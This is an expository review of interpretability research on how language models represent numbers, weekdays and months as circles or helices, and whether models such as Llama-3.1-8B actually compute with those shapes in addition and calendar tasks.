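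Fu and colleagues tested the addition-trained models with a circular probe, a two-dimensional projection fitted to place the last digits in order around a circle. The probe correctly classified 84% of held-out numbers for models trained on nine-digit sums and 11% for those trained on three-digit sums. The 84% result shows that such a projection exists, but not that the embeddings themselves form a ring, because a suitable projection can also arrange ten perpendicular clusters around a circle.

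The same caution applies to earlier work on pretrained models. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) fitted a separate circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the figure was below 20%. A single circular probe for the whole number recovered it less than 1% of the time.

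The Llama result is more informative than the Mistral one. Mistral's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so some of the digits are available from the input without learning. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) demonstrated this problem in transformers that read numbers digit by digit. A linear probe read the remainders that depend on the last few digits as accurately from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, about half of the range, so it has to learn the digits of those numbers.

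Levy and Geva also intervened in Llama 3 8B by moving a number to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should shift that digit by 5 and turn, for example, 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close in about half the cases. Their comparison method, which treats the number as a position on a straight line, produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The near misses are some evidence that the digits lie on a ring, because a slightly wrong rotation should land on a neighbouring digit.

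Levy and Geva presume that the digits are decimal because of the training data, since a model often has uses for a number's decimal digits. This explanation draws on both training-data statistics and the model's tasks, and their experiments don't separate the two.

Some number properties look more like plain directions. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics. The direction separating odd from even was almost perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the direction for size. But the sentences they gave the model included "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the model may have taken the distinction from the word "odd" rather than from the number.

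One could test the shape more directly by averaging the vectors for each last digit and comparing the distances between the averages. If the digits lie on a ring, 0 should be close to 1 and 9 and farthest from 5. If they form ten separate clusters at right angles, all the distances should be about the same.

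## Whether networks compute with the circles they have

Interventions show that language models read the day or month in a question from the circle of days or months, and that they add numbers using periodic features. But the one model that researchers have traced in detail doesn't add months by rotating the month circle.

### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every starting day or month and every interval up to one full cycle.

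| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

All three models have the circles, but GPT-2 can't do the tasks, so the researchers ran their interventions on the other two.

They fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the model's vectors at the token for the starting day. They then replaced the day's vector with one that had a different day's position on the circle, and set everything else to its average over all the prompts. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the new position is Thursday's, a model that uses the circle should answer Saturday.

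In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as inserting the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. In layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention also worked with the weekday plane that the autoencoder search had found without labels. With that plane, the new answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) exceeded the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle.

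So two coordinates are enough for these models to identify the starting day. The experiment doesn't show how they get from that day to the answer. Every day has its own position on the circle, so a model could read the position and then rotate it, look up the answer in a memorised table, or convert the day to a number. The experiment also replaced the rest of the vector with an average, so it doesn't show how much the models rely on the circle when the other information is present.

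### The number helix in addition

The evidence that the shape matters is more direct for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the right number's vector or an approximation of it. The table shows how much each replacement raised the correct answer's logit at the layer where it worked best.

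| Replacement for the number's vector | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix (a line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers most of the effect of the real vector, while a smooth polynomial with as many terms does much worse. Removing the helix's linear part makes little difference, so the periodic part provides most of the information GPT-J needs to compute the sum. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect.

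When the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide by 5 and round down, the nine principal components worked better than the helix, so the vectors for numbers must contain useful structure that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it to an answer. They argue that the model uses the Clock algorithm, in which adding numbers means adding angles. They suggest it uses this algorithm because it is more accurate, since GPT-J's straight-line representation of numbers is noisy and preliminary tests indicated that adding with it would produce many more errors.

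They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the core of the algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum also had a weaker effect than in the other models. They suspect this is because Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two together.

### Six months after August

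Feucht and colleagues looked for the same step in Llama-3.1-8B, using calendar questions as well as sums. They asked about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles.

They first trained a search procedure to find subspaces of at most 16 dimensions, out of the model's 4,096, that each carry a single quantity such as the starting month. To test a subspace, they copied its contents from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

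At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the interval gave the predicted answer in at least 93% of tests on months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, these swaps mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked in 85% to 98% of tests. The model therefore combines the two inputs mainly in that MLP.

If the model combined them by turning the month circle, the answer should lie on that circle right after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token for the starting month in every part of the network, but they couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Their probes searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle.

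Their next experiment is harder to explain away. They copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model responded with 14. Such transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of tests, and never produced a month. For questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, the model responded with different numbers. A circle with twelve positions puts 3 and 15 in the same place, so it couldn't have supplied the information that distinguishes them.

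The transfer also works in the other direction. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months makes the model answer February. For months, these transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40% of the time.

When the model answered month questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, the transfer still revealed the correct sum in 63% of tests. In those cases the model got the sum right but failed to convert it back into a month.

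Its errors follow a similar pattern. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher and the answer wrapped around into a new year. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Long intervals explain some of the difference, but the published figures imply only 67% accuracy on wrapped answers even for intervals of up to twelve months.

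Taken alone, this error pattern is weak evidence. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 144 month questions, 78 of which run past December, and it missed only one of the 144. That model is slightly older, though, and they used a different prompt and accepted only month names as answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy also depends heavily on wording, and fell to 19% when the question was about a pregnant woman's due date.

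### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose outputs lie largely in the answer subspace for addition. They set these neurons to zero and, separately, all the others in that MLP.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in this MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
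| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The calendar and clock figures are for intervals of up to one cycle. The same few neurons matter for all four tasks, but without them the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

The neurons form clusters, and each cluster responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 6 + 8, the clusters with periods 2, 5 and 10 represent remainders of 0, 4 and 4. A sum of 4 gives the same remainders, so these clusters alone can't distinguish 14 (February) from 4 (April). A circle of period 20 separates the two numbers by putting them on opposite sides. The short periods help to distinguish neighbouring sums. When the researchers zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to the answers next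 to it.

The neurons may also carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in Llama. The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which a gated neuron can do directly. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two weighted sums mainly for the starting point and the other mainly for the interval. But in ordinary addition, every neuron mixes both inputs in both sums, so the mechanism is less clear.

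To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on ordinary sums, then used them to change the network's internal sum as it answered calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. Averaged over many prompts, these changes had the predicted effect in all four tasks. But they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the method largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January".

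Goodfire, the company behind this research, concludes that the shapes are "real computational objects", but acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete because of the enlargement. The conclusion is well supported for the number circles, since the transfers between tasks and the removal of neurons provide consistent evidence without any enlargement.

### A circle with a different job

These results count both for and against the task-demand view. Llama-3.1-8B does not use the month circle to add months, although that was the obvious use for it. But the model does add by combining positions on circles, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. These circles represent numbers, and their periods suit decimal notation rather than the calendar.

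The model still appears to use the month circle, since interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that a closely related model reads the starting month from it. The two sets of results are consistent if the model identifies August from its position on the circle, converts it to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 to February. On this account, the circle identifies the month, and any arrangement that gave each month its own position could do the same.

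Goodfire attributes the detour to the network's limited number of parameters, which leads training to favour reusing a mechanism across similar tasks. This weakens a common form of the task-demand argument, because a network that has to solve a problem that wraps around at 12 may not need a representation with period 12. A general adding mechanism and a conversion step can be enough.

Weekdays fit this account less well. When Feucht and colleagues transferred weekday sums into ordinary addition, the results were four too high, as if Monday were day 5. In the experiment with enlarged circles, treating Saturday as 0 gave the best results, which would make Monday day 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although removing the 28 neurons shows that it uses the adding mechanism for weekdays.

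The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It doesn't test questions like "four months before July" or how far apart two months are, and either task might use the month circle differently. It also doesn't show how the model converts 14 to February. The circle for the answer appears a few layers after the addition, so it could be part of that conversion or just the form in which the model prepares its output.

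### Seven days or a continuous ring

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) experimented on this late circle in the same model. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 vectors over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order and moved the model's vector along the curve in small steps.

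As the researchers moved the vector along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probabilities shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to words that aren't days. The outputs also strayed further from the model's normal ones along the straight line, with an average score of 0.93, compared with 0.34 along the curve.

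Some of this result follows from the method, because the curve passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model normally gives those answers. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they specified a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for vectors that would produce it, without using the curve. The resulting path stayed closer to the curve than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42.

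Gupta and colleagues argue that the smoothness comes from intervening so late. Near the output, a small change in the vector translates fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities. They got the stepwise response in their own experiment by moving the day at layer 2, after which many layers still process the vector. On the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the later layers were 3.6 times as sensitive to movement along the ring when the vector was between two days as when it was at a day. For simple sentences about weekdays, the ratio was 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

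The regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. This agrees with an earlier test by Engels and colleagues, who placed Mistral's weekday vector at many points inside and outside the circle and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

A point between two days on the circle might represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As a sentence became less certain, the vector stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre, ending up 21% to 27% closer when both days were equally likely. The two groups of vectors were easiest to distinguish when the days were two or three apart, because neighbouring spokes are close together.

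They also checked nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. They replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and found that the preceding text mostly shifts the vectors for all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven separate clusters, where the vectors had at first seemed to fill the gaps between days.

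The two groups' results are compatible because Wurgaft and colleagues moved the answer just before the model produced it, while Gupta and colleagues moved the day named in the prompt. The evidence that the day in the prompt has seven discrete states is good but not conclusive. Researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the states that a network normally uses, and changes in the logits of the weekday names account for part of the pattern. Because weekdays are themselves discrete, the result also may not extend to continuous quantities such as colour.

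A network with discrete states for the days of the week could still compute by rotation, because one-seventh of a turn takes each day directly to the next. But discrete states are evidence against the ring representing time within the week as a continuous quantity.

### From use to origin

In the known cases, whether a network uses a circle doesn't reliably indicate whether the task or the text produced it. The table below classifies these cases by whether simple text statistics, such as word counts and co-occurrences, predict the shape, and whether the network uses it for a particular purpose.

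| | Used for this purpose | Not used for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Text statistics predict the shape** | Number features with periods 2, 5 and 10, for addition; the month circle in Llama 3 8B, for identifying the starting month | The month circles in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, for adding months by rotation |
| **Text statistics don't predict the shape** | Circles in small networks, for modular addition; the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for breaking lines | The sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network and the extra circles in the Pizza network, for modular addition |

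Every combination occurs. The month circle appears in both columns because whether a network uses it depends on the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference (2026)* describes a similar gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

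A feature's geometry may be clearest in layers where it has little effect on the model's output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how a model separates numbers with different digit counts. The separation was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but interventions there changed the model's confidence by at most 0.06. In layers 5 and 8, where the separation was less clear, they changed it by up to 0.62. A researcher who tested only the layer with the clearest separation would have concluded that the model hardly uses this information.

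Finding that a network doesn't use a circle for one task is therefore evidence only against that use. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't rotate the month circle to add, but similar vectors for December and January might still help it predict words like "snow" after either month. Training could also have built a circle for a purpose that later disappeared, as Zhong and colleagues suggest for the extra circles in their Pizza network.

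A network may learn a circle from its training text and only later start computing with it, much as GPT-2 small learned to add using the pretrained embeddings that Zhou and colleagues gave it. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work by Wurgaft and colleagues, attributes the weekday circle to the training data and also argues that the circle controls the model's answers.

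Finding that a network doesn't use a circle can be more informative than finding that it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finished model has a 90% chance of adding months by rotating the month circle if training built the circle for that task, and a 40% chance if the circle came from co-occurrence. Finding rotation would then favour the task explanation by a factor of 2.25, while finding no rotation would favour the co-occurrence explanation by a factor of 6. Finding no rotation is the stronger evidence whenever the task explanation makes rotation very likely and the co-occurrence explanation leaves it uncertain.

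GPT-2 is the simplest evidence of this kind, since it formed a month circle without learning to add months. Llama-3.1-8B did learn to add months, but its circle could have formed in the same way.
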